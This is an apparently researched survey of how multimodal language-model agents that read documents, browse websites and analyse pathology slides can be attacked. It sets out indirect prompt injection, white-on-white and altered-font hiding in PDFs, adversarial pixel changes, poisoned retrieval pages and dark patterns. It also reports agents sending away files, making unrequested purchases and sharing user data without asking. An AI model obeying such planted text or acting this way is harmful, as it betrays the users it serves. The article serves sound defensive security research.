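# Attack surfaces of multimodal language-model agents that read documents, navigate websites and analyse pathology images

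## How the three kinds of agent work and where outsiders can reach them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Software turns a VLM into an agent by running it in a loop in which the model reads its surroundings, chooses an action or a tool, receives the result and chooses again. These agents now read contracts and job applications, operate websites on a user's behalf and examine digitised slides of human tissue. The material they work on nearly always comes from someone else, such as the applicant who wrote a CV, the shop that built a web page or the laboratory that stained and scanned the tissue. Anyone who can change that material may be able to change what the agent does. Security researchers call all of these openings together the attack surface.

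The contents of a file or picture can steer a VLM, but not a photo viewer, because of the form in which the VLM receives its input.

### From pixels and words to one sequence

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. The software resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder, a network pretrained on images, cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels square and computes features for each patch. A small connecting network then pools every two-by-two block of patches into a single vector and projects it into the same numerical space as the text, producing a vision token.

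Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 16 × 16 = 256 vision tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The ZAYA1 recipe would make 1,024 tokens from the same image. With either method, a full screenshot takes up about as much of the input as a few paragraphs of prose, which leaves few tokens to represent small text.

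After this step the picture gets little special treatment. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, the patch vectors simply join the model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating structured medical reports, likens the image to a run of "visual words" that usually precedes the written prompt. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, each with probability

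$$P(y_i \mid v_1,\dots,v_k,\; x_1,\dots,x_l,\; y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where the *v* are vision tokens, the *x* are text tokens and the *y* are the tokens of the answer so far. Everything to the right of the bar can influence the next word. Nothing there records which *x* came from the user and which came from a stranger's file. Some designs do handle image tokens separately (ZAYA1-VL passes them through extra adapter weights), but that registers only that a token came from a picture, and tells the model nothing about who made the picture. The sequences are also long. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes inputs of up to 256,000 tokens that mix text and images freely, so one short request from the user may sit among hundreds of pages by other people.

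### Prompt injection

A prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text comes from a third party rather than the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a study of attacks on real applications with language models built in. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A visual prompt injection puts the words or interface elements inside an image or screenshot.

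Developers try to prevent this by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that name its role, such as system (the developer's standing instructions), user or tool output. They then train the model to rank these roles, so that it uses tool output as information but never follows it as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether this ranking survives inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then put the users' words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four open models, the way the text sounded outweighed its tag, and the probes still assigned it to the user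 with a probability of 76 to 88% and to the tool with at most 20%.

The same paper links this to the success of attacks. An agent summarised web pages that contained a command to send away a secret file, and only the framing around the command varied. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models behave the same way internally.

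Earlier measurements support this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and credited a model for executing it in the instruction part and ignoring it in the data part. *ASIDE* (2025), which reuses the protocol, puts the test set at 9,160 pairs. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and GPT-4 separated the two worse than the older GPT-3.5. The experiment used the user's message as a rough stand-in for data, and the models tested are now outdated, but the weakness evidently persists in newer ones.

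David C doubts that better training can remove this weakness, and he compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent that attack by telling the database engine which part is data, so the engine cannot execute that part. A language model has no such engine. It predicts the next token, and defences that mark or rank text add a distinction that this mechanism lacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not a hard boundary.

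Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, go further and claim a proof. Suppose an ideal observer must tell from a token's internal representation whether it came from a trusted source, with both origins equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

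where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted representations look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. The error vanishes only when the overlap does, and at the input the overlap is plain, since the word "write" has one vector whoever typed it.

The argument is weaker than its headline suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the overlap deeper in the network, where position and role tags have had their effect. The property they prove unattainable is also narrow. It requires that a change of encoding alone never alter a decision such as whether to call a tool. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks succeed. Its most useful part is perhaps the list of designs it does not cover: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally cannot pass from one to the other, and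 permission checks outside the model.

Vision-language models (VLMs) can follow instructions written in images, though at present they favour instructions given as text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested six VLMs with pairs of incompatible instructions, one as text and one written in an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. Each model followed either instruction almost perfectly when it appeared alone. When the two appeared together, the models favoured the text, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to training, because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with text. When they fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions rendered as images, attacks delivered by image succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They expect that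 training an agent to operate screens would also narrow the gap.

### The loop in three settings

An agent starts with a system prompt, a list of tools and the user's request. On each turn, the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a web search or a payment. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns. Outsiders' content therefore makes up a growing share of the input as the agent works, and a sentence fetched on one turn can affect what the agent does on the next.

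A document agent can read a file in several ways. It can extract a PDF's text layer, the stored machine-readable characters, which may differ from what the page displays. It can also run optical character recognition (OCR) on an image of the page, or pass the image straight to the VLM. Some systems combine these methods. The Qwen team, for example, trained its model on long documents with the page images first and the extracted text after them. If the file is long, a retrieval step splits it into passages and fetches those that seem relevant to the question. The model then answers or calls a tool. Because these methods can produce different text from the same file, an author may be able to hide text from a human reader that the agent still receives.

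In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park demonstrated the whole attack path on Pandora, an agent that the security company Trend Micro built for such tests. He uploaded a Word document with a hidden program, and Pandora extracted the contents and placed them in the prompt. A crafted query from the user then triggered the code tool, and the program ran and sent data to an outside server. Trend Micro had deliberately given Pandora unrestricted code execution and internet access, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on commercial products.

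A web agent works from the DOM, the browser's structured representation of a page, which includes elements that are not on display, or from a screenshot. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write the screenshot version as

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t).$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *h* the history of earlier screens and actions, *x* the current screenshot, π the model and *a* the next action. The model describes the action in ordinary language, such as "click the checkout button". Grounding turns that description into a particular element or screen position, and the software clicks or types there. An attacker who controls part of the page alters only *x*. The altered page may contain written commands or an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to pixels that a person would hardly notice. All this can happen in the user's own browser, where the same-origin policy normally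 stops one website from reading another's data.

A pathology agent starts with a whole-slide image (WSI), a digitised glass slide that often has billions of pixels. It chooses regions of the image and cuts them into small tiles. A patch encoder, a pretrained network known in the literature as a pathology foundation model, turns the tiles into numerical features. A language model then drafts the report from these features.

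### Who can alter the input

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. What someone can change follows mostly from their place in the workflow.

| Agent | Who | What they can alter | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Author or co-editor of a file | Visible words, text layer, embedded images | Text extraction, OCR or page image |
| Document | Sender of an email | Message body and attachments | Tool output |
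| Web | Owner of the page | The entire page: DOM, layout, pop-ups, images | DOM, screenshot and grounding |
| Web | Commenter, reviewer or seller | Their own post, listing or product picture | Part of the DOM or screenshot |
| Web | Advertiser | Words, image and link in the advertising slot | Part of the DOM or screenshot |
| Pathology | Laboratory staff | Labels and pen marks on the glass, scanning | The WSI, before tiling |
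| Pathology | External imaging provider | The image file and the data stored with it | The WSI, on its arrival |
| All three | Someone inside the network | Stored files and files in transit | Between storage and the agent |

Zhang and colleagues use the document positions in their threat model, and Du and colleagues distinguish website owners from people who contribute content. Du and colleagues review studies that tested attacks from both of these website positions. In one study, attackers posted as ordinary users on sites like Reddit and GitHub. In others, they owned the site and added pop-ups or hidden page elements. The advertiser position extends the contributor position, since an advertisement is third-party content on someone else's page. The pathology positions are inferences from the route a slide takes from the bench to the screen, and are less well supported than the others until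 someone documents attacks from them.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's weights, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and watch the output. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know only the vision encoder. This is plausible in practice, because Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL both build on the SigLIP family of encoders, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started from published weights. Planting instructions takes less knowledge. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' threat model controls one document or one tool output, cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, and knows neither the weights nor the list of tools. However, the attacker can query the agent without limit and so can test attacks in advance.

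### Three sources of harm

A malicious third party attacks through the material the agent reads, and the user is usually the victim. Zhang and colleagues call an injection in a file that the user uploads "direct", even if somebody else wrote it. The definition above classes it as indirect if a third party planted it, a difference that matters when comparing results across papers. A third party can also do harm without giving any instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call while the agent does exactly what its user asked. For example, a false account number on an invoice can misdirect a payment that the user requested.

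A malicious user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) studies users who write a forbidden request into an image, or split it between image and text so that its meaning appears only when the model combines them. Malicious users and third parties require different defences. For example, asking the user to confirm a payment may stop a third party, but it is useless against a user who wants the forbidden result.

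Agents can also make errors when nobody is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues gave three models real software faults to repair and delivered every tool output as an image. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% of the tasks, the same share as with text, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. A single misread character can spoil a repair, and the model may then give a wrong answer confidently. Another source of error is incidental prompt injection, in which text in an image, such as a pen note on a slide, influences the model's output although nobody intended an attack.

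### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines that goal. The same run can therefore give very different rates. In a hypothetical test, an agent processes 100 invoices, each containing a planted instruction to pay a different account. The agent's summary names the attacker's account as the payee in 40 cases, and the agent calls the payment tool in 25. The money would arrive in 10 of those 25, because in the other 15 the agent garbles a digit or the bank refuses the transfer. The ASR is 40% if a wrong answer counts as success, 25% if an attempted action counts, and 10% if only a completed action counts.

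Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues count any call to the attacker's chosen function, whatever its arguments, so an agent can answer all the user's questions correctly and still fail. On the other, AgentDojo, which simulates banking, email and travel tasks, they require the exact outcome. When they also counted botched attempts there, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 mini reading planted text from images rose from 7.7% to 12.3%.

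The number of tries matters at least as much. Sansoterra and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B complied with requests split across image and text 13.2% of the time on a single try. When they generated three answers and counted an attack as successful if any of them complied, the rate was 38.6%.

Such attack success rates varied widely for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under AgentDojo's default system prompt, no attack in Zhang and colleagues' trials succeeded, and the transcripts showed that the model often put off vague financial requests. After the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act, seven fixed attack texts succeeded on 1.5% of the test cases. On the banking tasks, the rate was 97.6% when they pooled every attack found by automated search and paid human experts.

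## Hidden text, forged pages and misreadings in documents

A PDF invoice stores character codes with instructions for drawing them in a certain font, size, colour and position, and a viewer follows those instructions to produce the page a person sees. Text extraction keeps the characters but loses most of the drawing instructions, whereas a page image shows roughly what the person sees. Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments, and one invoice displays an account number ending in 17. How an attacker could divert that payment depends on whether the agent reads the extracted text or the page image, and so do the mistakes the agent is likely to make without an attacker.

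### How a file hides text from people

People most often hide text in a document by printing it in the background colour, usually white on white, according to *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of hidden instructions in PDF and HTML files. They can also shrink the type until it looks like a thin line, make it transparent, cover it with a picture or place it beyond the edge of the page. PDF has layers that an author can switch off, and a drawing mode that makes text invisible but still selectable. Scanning software uses that mode legitimately to put searchable text under the image of a page. HTML allows most of the same tricks, and its comments stay in the source but never appear on screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape.

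An altered font is harder to notice because it adds no text. A font links each character code to a shape, and an attacker who changes the links can make the viewer draw a 7 where the file stores a 1. The invoice would then display the account number ending in 17, but the extraction software would return a different one. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that this mismatch is older than language-model agents. *PDF Mirage*, a 2017 security paper, used it against online services that processed PDFs.

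Extraction programs also differ in which text they extract. The common tool pdftotext skips switched-off layers and anything outside the page's outer boundary, but Murray found in August 2025 that ChatGPT received text hidden in both places. A company that screens files with one program while its agent uses another may therefore approve text it never checked.

Murray collected 113 real documents with hidden instructions, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints. In almost all the CVs, the applicant had instructed the model to recommend hiring them. The motives in the other documents were more mixed. One preprint contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to insert an odd phrase into its review, which was meant to catch reviewers who had used a model. The owner of one web page told the model to delete all data.

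### What models do with hidden instructions

*Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small controlled test using sums that any model should get right. Each PDF contained a question such as 1 + 2, with multiple-choice or true-or-false answers. Some files began with a line, in either black or white text, telling the model to skip the question and give a specified answer.

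In the files with a single question, seven of the injected lines named a wrong or nonexistent answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed all seven in both black and white. DeepSeek-V3 followed all seven in black but none in white. Three models that reason at length before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) never followed the white lines. Of the black lines, DeepSeek-R1 followed five, Gemini 2.5 Pro two and o3 none. Gemini 2.5 Flash was erratic and got the true-or-false question wrong even without an injection.

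Guo and colleagues interpret the results for white text as robustness, but file handling is another possible explanation. Text extraction ignores colour, so a model that received only extracted text would get the same input from the white and black versions and should respond the same way to both, as GPT-4o did. The DeepSeek models responded differently to the two colours, which suggests that the software around them dropped the white line or that they worked from the page's appearance. If so, their results reflect how a service handles files and provide little evidence about the models' judgement. The result for o3 is better evidence of resistance because o3 also ignored the black line. The test is very small, with one recorded answer per condition, and all six models are now old.

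Larger tests have come from automated peer review, partly because authors have an obvious motive to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a *Nature* report on white-on-white text as evidence that some authors hide instructions in their submissions. The machine-learning conference ICLR now treats such instructions as research misconduct.

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, summarise the main experiments. Keuper had several models review 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024, with and without simple instructions hidden in white text. The instructions made some models' reviews strongly positive, in some cases with perfect acceptance scores. However, many of the models already leaned heavily towards accepting the clean papers, so a high acceptance rate for tampered papers does not by itself show that the attack worked. *Give a Positive Review Only*, which used 100 submissions and three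 AI reviewers, found that a fixed hidden instruction raised scores significantly. Refining the instruction against a stand-in reviewer brought ratings close to the maximum within a few rounds, and some of the effect carried over to other models.

In their own experiment, Gharami and colleagues hid instructions in ICLR papers and asked ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini-Pro for strict reviews. Most of the recommendations were "weak accept", but the researchers report no baseline scores for the same papers without the instructions, so the reader cannot tell how much the attack contributed.

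*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured changes in score using 50 rejected papers and several automated review systems. The paper's own system had the smallest average change, but the standard deviation of its changes was 1.85 for the scores it gave and 2.46 for the scores that a separate model predicted from its reviews. Individual papers' scores can therefore change a lot even when the average change is small, and an author who cheats needs only one paper to benefit.

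*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that authors can game AI reviewers without hidden text, by revising only a paper's presentation. A search for hidden text would not detect this.

### Detecting text that the page does not show

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built CrackedPDFs to test detectors of hidden instructions, and did not measure whether any model obeyed them. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, from fourteen templates. From these they produced 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contained a hidden instruction. The rest were clean originals or "matched confounders", harmless variants included so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing that software had modified a file. The hidden text varied in position (off the page, near the margin or inside it) and appearance (invisible, tiny, white or low in contrast). The researchers kept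 a tampered file only if text extraction found the instruction but OCR on the displayed page did not.

They then tested detectors on 2,919 files whose base documents were not used in training. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections in text, received only the extracted text and caught about a quarter of the tampered files. A detector that combined the extracted text with evidence from the PDF's structure, such as off-page positions and white type, caught 971 of 973 but raised 78 false alarms among the 1,946 harmless files. Its accuracy on just the pairs of tampered files and matched confounders was 95.9%, or about 80 errors in 1,946 files. Almost all the false alarms must therefore have been on the confounders, at a rate of roughly 8%. The detector seems to react partly to harmless modifications, which are common in real offices.

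The detector's performance also depended on the hiding method. Acrostics spell out an instruction through the arrangement of ordinary text. When the researchers left them out of the training data, the detector scored the tampered file higher than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Another detector, which used only word statistics, achieved perfect scores because the researchers had wrapped every hidden instruction in standard marker words, and it had learned to recognise these artificial words. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore make no claim about real-world PDFs, scans or attackers who adapt to the detector.

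Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the text in the file with the text on the displayed page:

1. It extracts each block of text and looks for passages that resemble known instructions to a model, such as a request for a positive review.
2. If it finds one, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block and runs OCR on that image.
3. It lists the words that appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR result.
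4. It raises an alarm if these missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The comparison does not depend on how someone hid the text. Murray made 26 files to cover the different methods, including an altered font that drew every character as a blank, and PhantomLint found the instruction in all of them. It also found all 113 hidden instructions in the real documents and correctly ignored six documents with visible ones. Murray then ran it on 3,257 papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2025. It flagged three (about 0.09%), all false alarms caused by OCR errors. Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a laptop.

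The perfect detection rate gives little idea of how PhantomLint would handle unfamiliar wording, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching Google for common phrases, some of which are also on the tool's own list. The low rate of false alarms is more useful. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 invoices, a 0.09% rate would mean about nine false alarms, while the CrackedPDFs detector's 4% rate would mean about 400. A clerk could investigate nine files but would probably start to ignore 400. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different documents.

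Murray designed PhantomLint to find only hidden instructions, so it lets visible ones through, although a model may follow either kind. It cannot compare words inside a picture with the text layer if the text layer does not contain them. It also misses hidden data that does not resemble an instruction. If an altered font changes only the account number on an invoice, the first step does not flag the digits as suspicious, so the comparison that would have exposed the change never runs.

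### Forged page images

An agent that reads page images avoids most hidden text. Guo and colleagues gave their models screenshots of two of the PDFs, and none of the models could see the white line. However, the image offers an attacker a different target. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, altered the pixels of invoice pages so that models reading them without OCR would give an answer of the attacker's choice. In simplified form, they looked for the change δ that solves

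$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,q,\,y^{t}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where *x* is the page, *q* the question and *y*<sup>t</sup> the answer the attacker wants. The function φ is the resizing and other preparation that the model's software applies to the page. The loss *L* is small when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer, and ε limits how far any pixel may change. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel lowers the loss, apply it and repeat.

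Pintore and colleagues tested two document models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each. When they altered the whole page to change a single answer, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. When they confined the changes to a small square in one corner, which a reader might take for a stamp or logo, it succeeded almost 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and under 20% on Donut. Answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same, so checking the date and the supplier's name would probably not have revealed the attack. Changing several answers at once was much harder, and on Donut the success rate was close to zero even with two answers.

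These figures are upper limits. The attacker in the experiment had the model's weights, knew the exact question and could imitate the software that prepared the page. Pintore and colleagues did not test whether a forged page would work on a different model. The models are small, date from 2022 and 2023, and answered questions about these invoices poorly even before the attack. The planted answers were phrases such as "No Answer" or "Retry". The researchers expect the method to work equally well for an amount of money, but did not test this.

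### A planted page in a document store

Many agents do not receive a document from the user but search for it in a store of thousands of pages. In a visual store every entry is a page image. An embedding model *E* turns the question *q* and each page *I* into vectors, and the software retrieves the *k* pages whose vectors are most similar to that of the question:

$$R(q)=\operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{I}\; S\big(E(q),E(I)\big).$$

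A VLM then answers from the retrieved pages. An attacker who adds a page to the store must therefore get the search model to select it and the VLM to give the desired answer. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of a single page to do both and added it to a store of 1,000 pages.

The researchers first assumed an attacker who had the weights of both models. The search ranked the planted page first for the target question every time with CLIP, an older embedding model, and in 40 to 80% of runs with ColPali and GME, two newer models built for document search. The page never came up for unrelated questions, which would make it hard to discover.

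Retrieving the attacker's page did not guarantee the answer the attacker wanted. Shereen and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the attacker's text, where 1 is an exact match and a value near 0 means no resemblance. In one set of tests with a single VLM and one retrieved page, the average score was 1.00 with CLIP, 0.56 with GME and −0.11 with ColPali. When the software retrieved five pages, the attack failed with all three. After the researchers redesigned the page for that setting, the attack recovered only with CLIP, where the average score was 0.57.

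The pixel attack failed completely when the attacker had no access to the models. A page designed for one pair of models never appeared in the search results of a different pair, even when the researchers had optimised it against several models together. Pages with readable, misleading text worked better and required no knowledge of the models' weights. The researchers made them by asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a page that would attract the question and suggest the false answer. The search ranked Gemini's pages first in 60 to 100% of runs, but the answers were hardly closer to the attacker's text than with a page that had no effect. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20 to 40% of runs, but they influenced the answer more when the VLM received them.

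*Vis-Poison* (2026) describes a more careful version of this approach. The attacker takes an image that the search would already retrieve for the question and edits only the detail on which the answer depends. In the paper's example, the attacker changes the feet in a photograph of a rooster, so that a question about the number of toes gets the wrong answer. The search still finds the image because it remains relevant as a whole, and the question then directs the model to the altered part. The study deals with images in general, but the same method would work on a supplier's old invoice if the attacker changed the account number.

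### Misreadings without an attacker

The usual accuracy scores give little warning of the errors that matter in an invoice. If a page has 2,000 characters and the software misreads one digit of the amount, its character accuracy is 99.95%. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, designed a benchmark around this problem. They first decided how serious each kind of error is. Reading 1,250 as 1,350 should cost a lot, for example, and writing it as 1250 should cost nothing. For most types of content, the score of a page is then

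$$S=\min(m,c),$$

where *m* measures how much of the page the software recovered and *c* is a ceiling that falls with every serious error. A single critical error should take at least ten points out of 100 from an otherwise correct page, however long the page is.

The benchmark has 4,317 pages and covers text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the location of items on the page. The best specialised document parser scored 90.1 and the best general VLM 85.7. These scores are not percentages of correct pages, but they show that current systems still lose a noticeable share of the points when a benchmark penalises changed facts. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells its own parser, and they set the penalties by their own judgement, so the gap between the two kinds of system needs independent confirmation.

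Some of the hardest cases in ParseBench-2 also affect agents that rely on the text layer. In a contract or a corrected invoice, a line through an amount means it no longer applies. Plain text extraction usually drops the line and keeps the amount, so the agent receives the old and new figures with no sign of which is valid. Software can also recover every number in a table but attach some of them to the wrong heading.

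Models read tables less accurately when image quality is poor. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares clean, artificially degraded and real-world versions of 212 finance pages, and scores tables from 0 to 100 by how closely their structure and contents match the original. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 90.0 on clean pages to 81.7 on real-world ones, and Kimi K2.6 from 87.2 to 83.8. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, fell from 81.9 to 65.3. Newer models evidently don't always read tables better, and a test on clean PDFs is weak evidence of how well a model reads photographs of crumpled receipts.

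Unlike older OCR software, VLMs can silently correct the text they transcribe, because they predict likely text as well as recognising shapes. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) printed 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean with about 5% of the characters deliberately wrong but still legible, and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. A faithful system would copy "prbolem" as it stands, but many VLMs wrote "problem". Such corrections made up 59% of the errors on scrambled English words for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, and 27% for Qwen3.5-4B. Two traditional OCR programs made no such corrections, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so the error is not inevitable in a VLM.

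The altered words also led Qwen3-VL-4B to misread unaltered words on the same page, at up to 7.3 times the normal rate. Lee and colleagues altered only words of four or more characters, and their results do not show how often a model would "correct" an account number. Digits may be safer because they have no dictionary spelling. A misspelt company name or an unusual product code is closer to what the study tested.

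When part of a page is illegible, a model may invent the missing text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* deals with models that override text they can see, whereas *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tests models on text that nobody could read, using blurred identity cards and partly covered documents. In one example, the unit of the dose on a medical prescription is clear but the frequency is not. The model should report that the frequency is unreadable, but one that has learned from many prescriptions can easily supply a plausible frequency. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about damaged archives, using historical documents from Uruguay. Most benchmarks consist of clean modern pages, where guessing from context improves the score. On a faded page, the same guessing produces fluent sentences that are not in the original, and a low character error rate (CER) does not rule them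 out.

### The same invoice read both ways

Processing the invoice with the account number ending in 17 can go wrong in at least five ways. In the hypothetical cases below, the attacker's account number ends in 71.

| Problem with the invoice | Text extraction returns | A VLM reading the image returns | Do the readings differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text tells the agent to pay 71 | 17, plus the instruction | 17 | Yes |
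| An altered font draws 17 where the file stores 71 | 71 | 17 | Yes |
| A small patch of altered pixels targets the VLM | 17 | 71, if the attack works | Yes |
| The page is a faint scan with no text layer | Nothing | 17, or a guess | No comparison possible |
| A forger has visibly replaced 17 with 71 | 71 | 71 | No |

A company that compared the two readings would notice the first three problems, which it would miss with only one reading. The comparison has to include the account number. PhantomLint would probably catch only the white text, because the other cases contain no suspicious phrase. Its OCR program might also read the third invoice correctly, since the attacker designed the patch to mislead a different model. The software therefore needs to compare the text layer with the output of the agent's own VLM.

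A VLM given both the page image and the extracted text receives the hidden text and the altered pixels together, and may rely on one without comparing them. The experiments in *Render Before Reading* suggest that it would often follow the text, at least where the two contain conflicting instructions. A separate program that checks whether the two account numbers match does not have this weakness.

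Such a program has nothing to compare when the document is a faint scan without a text layer. If scanning software has added a text layer, that layer comes from the same poor image and may contain the same mistake. The comparison also misses the visible forgery, because both readings are accurate and the document itself is false. To catch it, the company has to check the account number against a supplier record that it obtained independently of the invoice.

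## Instructions planted in web pages

A document agent often finishes with an answer or a single tool call, whereas a web agent takes a series of small actions, each of which may change something on a site before the user sees it. An agent asked to buy a kettle for under £30 may click the wrong one, or pay for a warranty that the shop has added to the basket, even if nobody has attacked it. An attacker who can add text to the page may get the agent to do something unrelated to the purchase.

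### Errors on ordinary pages

*MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 13 models with 34 kinds of task on websites and in phone apps. On one set of 100 shopping tasks, the best agent, built on GPT-4o, got 56% right, and the weakest, built on the small open model MiniCPM-o 2.6, got 32%. No agent scored above 38% at finding things on a code-sharing site.

A single accuracy figure covers several kinds of error. The agent may misread the page, or it may choose the right action but fail at grounding and click a neighbouring button. Unclear instructions cause further errors. On website tasks, the agents responded to them with a plausible but wrong interpretation 51 to 69% of the time.

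The agents also took actions nobody had requested. In the shopping tests, they made redundant purchases in 20% of cases with GPT-4o and 42% with InternVL2-8B. On social media, the rate of unintended actions ranged from 30% to 49%. Yang and colleagues label these figures "attack success rates", although no attacker took part.

All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer agents do far better on simple pages. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave six agents, including one built on GPT-5, short tasks such as buying a bouquet on a plain shop page. Every agent succeeded in at least 98.7% of attempts. When the researchers added one misleading element to each page, success rates fell to between 20 and 37%.

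### Pages designed to mislead people

A dark pattern is an interface element that steers users into a choice they did not intend. Site owners and advertisers use dark patterns widely, aiming them at people rather than agents. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer-protection bodies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a typical result, in which an agent agrees to share the user's information for personalised advertising without asking the user.

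Cuvin and colleagues used 600 pages that they generated and 100 real pages that they had saved. Agents could avoid each dark pattern and still complete the user's task. They did what the pattern's designer wanted in 60 to 79% of attempts on the generated pages and 55 to 71% on the real ones, compared with 31% and 33% for people. No agent took the unwanted action on generated pages without the dark pattern, so the pattern must have caused it.

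The table breaks down the results for the generated pages. The kettle examples are hypothetical.

| Dark pattern | Example | Six agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A warranty is already in the basket | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | A timer counts down to the end of the offer | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | The dearer kettle has the only bright button | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
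| Social proof | A notice claims 200 sales today | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | A pop-up covers the price comparison | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | Registration looks compulsory but is not | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

People also did badly against sneaking, and one agent did slightly better than they did. The gap between people and agents was widest for social proof. An agent may treat a claim about how many others are buying as information about the product, while most people have learned to discount it.

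The software that generated the pages made each dark pattern harder to resist based on one agent's attempt at the task, which could have inflated the rates at which agents followed the patterns. Similar results on real pages suggest that any inflation was small. Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and models that reason for longer are more susceptible. Their main comparison gives little support to this claim, since GPT-5 followed the dark patterns on the generated pages less often than the older GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5%).

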